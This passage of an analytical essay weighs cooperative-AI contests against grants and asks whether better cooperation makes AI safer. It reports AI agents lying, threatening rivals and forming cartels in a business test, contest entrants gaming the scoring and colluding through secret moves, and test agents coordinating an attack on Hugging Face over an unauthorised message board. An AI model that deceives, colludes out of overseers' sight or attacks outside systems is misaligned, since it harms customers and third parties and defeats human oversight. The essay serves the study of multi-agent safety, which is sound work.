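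Another grant, of £166,370, helped a new group at the University of Oxford hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. He was still in the field four years later. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) lists him as a speaker on the security of interacting agents. Grant recipients can't be fairly compared with the leading contestants, because too little is known about the contestants' later work and because grant-makers pick people who look likely to stay.

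Eugene Vinitsky's project at New York University is a closer price comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave it $150,974 to study how agents can quickly adapt to unfamiliar partners, using a version of the board game Diplomacy. That is almost the same problem that Melting Pot posed, and the grant cost slightly more than the contest. The grant pays for one team's sustained work, while the contest produced 23 attempts, several of which exploited the scoring, and a chance that some entrants would continue unpaid. A funder who already knows a good researcher with a good idea should probably choose the grant. A contest is more attractive when the funder doesn't know who the good researchers are.

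Nine out of ten applicants in the first round didn't get a fellowship, which suggests that interest wasn't the main shortage. If many of them were capable, a contest that attracted another hundred people would mostly add to the number turned away, and the money would do more good if spent on fellowships. However, some applicants may have been unsuitable or found funding elsewhere. Contests could also help with selection, since a committee can learn things about an applicant from a working agent that it can't learn from an application form.

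Summer schools teach the subject more directly than contests do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes five days of talks, poster sessions and team projects in Toronto, where participants drafted research proposals and looked for weaknesses in them. Tilli reports that 74% of those who attended in 2024 said the school had increased their motivation to pursue careers in cooperative AI. People tend to feel motivated at the end of a good week, so this isn't evidence that they changed careers. Tilli acknowledges that the foundation's work usually takes years to show measurable results. The Concordia organisers surveyed their finalists but published nothing about whether they wanted to stay in the field.

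The programmes can also contribute to one another. The best poster at the 2026 school was Claude Formanek's "Molten Pot", on data and tests for social reinforcement learning. The title suggests that the work was influenced by the Melting Pot software, though not necessarily by the contest.

### Does better cooperation make AI safer?

All of this assumes that it is worth making agents better at cooperating. The organisers aimed for differential progress, meaning progress that favours cooperation over coercion, but Trivedi and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is that an agent that can credibly commit to a peaceful agreement may also be able to make credible threats.

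The ability to make binding commitments can help agents cooperate or extort each other. In an invented example, two agents hold land worth 10 points each, and a fight would leave each with 2. An agent that can bind itself can promise to keep off the other's land in return for the same promise, and both keep their 10 points. But it can also demand 6 points' worth of land and bind itself to fight if the other refuses. The victim gives in, because keeping 4 points is better than keeping 2, and the aggressor ends with 16. The threat wouldn't work if the aggressor couldn't bind itself, because the victim would know that the aggressor would lose 8 points by fighting. The total is 20 in both cases, so even a score that added up everyone's rewards would be the same for the promise and the extortion.

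Persuasion seemed to set Concordia's best agents apart from the baseline. It raises the same worry, because an agent that can persuade a hesitant worker to join a strike could also persuade a customer to overpay.

People inside the field make this objection themselves. In 2025 the foundation funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of AI systems' ability to coerce. In its summary of the grant, the foundation states that some of the abilities behind coercion are also essential for cooperation. At the 2026 summer school, Hammond told participants to consider the risk that a project will backfire and the problem of dual use, meaning that a result can serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

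This problem has recently appeared in industry. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained its Claude models to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for a later model. Melting Pot's organisers also wanted agents that others couldn't easily exploit, and a cartel is successful cooperation between sellers at their customers' expense.

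The organisers' best defence is that models don't automatically become more cooperative as they become more intelligent, so somebody has to work on cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and Shirado that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. In the essay's own experiments, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once.

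This is good evidence that general progress won't solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence for contests like these two. In game theory, defecting is the rational choice for a self-interested player in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so the models may have reasoned correctly. If so, at least part of the remedy is to change the rules, for example by adding enforceable contracts or reputations that carry over between interactions. Entrants in the Melting Pot and Concordia contests built agents to play under fixed rules, but a contest could instead have entrants improve the rules for a fixed set of agents. That would also spread fewer powerful negotiating techniques.

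Organisers could measure whether a design favours cooperation over coercion by running the winning agent and the baseline in two sets of scenarios, one where agents can gain together and one where the only way to gain is to threaten or deceive. If the winner did 20 points better than the baseline in the first set but only 2 points better in the second, the organisers would have a strong claim to differential progress. A 20-point improvement in both sets would show only that the winner was a more effective negotiator. Neither contest included such a test, so it remains unclear whether they advanced safety and not just social skill.

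### Attention after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack.

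*Fortune* covered the findings on the day they appeared, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". The attack has almost certainly drawn more public attention to multi-agent safety than both contests together.

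Attention makes a field less neglected only if it leads more people to work on it, and there is some sign that the foundation hopes it will. Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, uses the attack and two other incidents to argue that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe group, and ends by inviting experienced and junior researchers to get in touch. The foundation is recruiting by pointing to real events, without offering prize money.

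It is less clear that these recruits would work on the problem the contests posed. The OpenAI agents cooperated when they were supposed to work independently, and Anderson reports that they succeeded partly by using methods other agents had shared. OpenAI thinks an important cause was that it trained agents to work under other agents' direction, so nothing connects the attack to research on cooperative AI. But the attack strengthens the critics' case, because agents better at finding and coordinating with partners would be more dangerous in the same position.

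The secret opening moves in Melting Pot's winning entry exposed a flaw in the scoring, but they also demonstrated collusion in a setting where nobody could get hurt. A future contest could focus on collusion. Some teams would build agents that try to coordinate in secret, and others would build monitors that try to catch them. A separate prize could go to agents that decline to join in.

Outsiders could rerun such a contest's released scenarios as often as they liked, with a different model or message board, which they can't do with a real incident like the Hugging Face attack. There also seems to be demand for better tests. Anderson found hardly any multi-agent evaluations in the documents that AI companies publish about the safety of new models, apart from Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for one Anthropic model. If companies adopted a contest's scenarios, the contest would make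 multi-agent safety less neglected even if it recruited no one to the field.

The Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the $10 million fund, which the Cooperative AI Foundation announced on 11 June, a month before the attack. It may have affected who applied, because the call stayed open until 8 August. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the applications, could ask applicants when they started their proposals and what drew them to the subject. Listing "a contest" and "the Hugging Face attack" among the possible answers would be an easy and fairly direct way to compare their influence.
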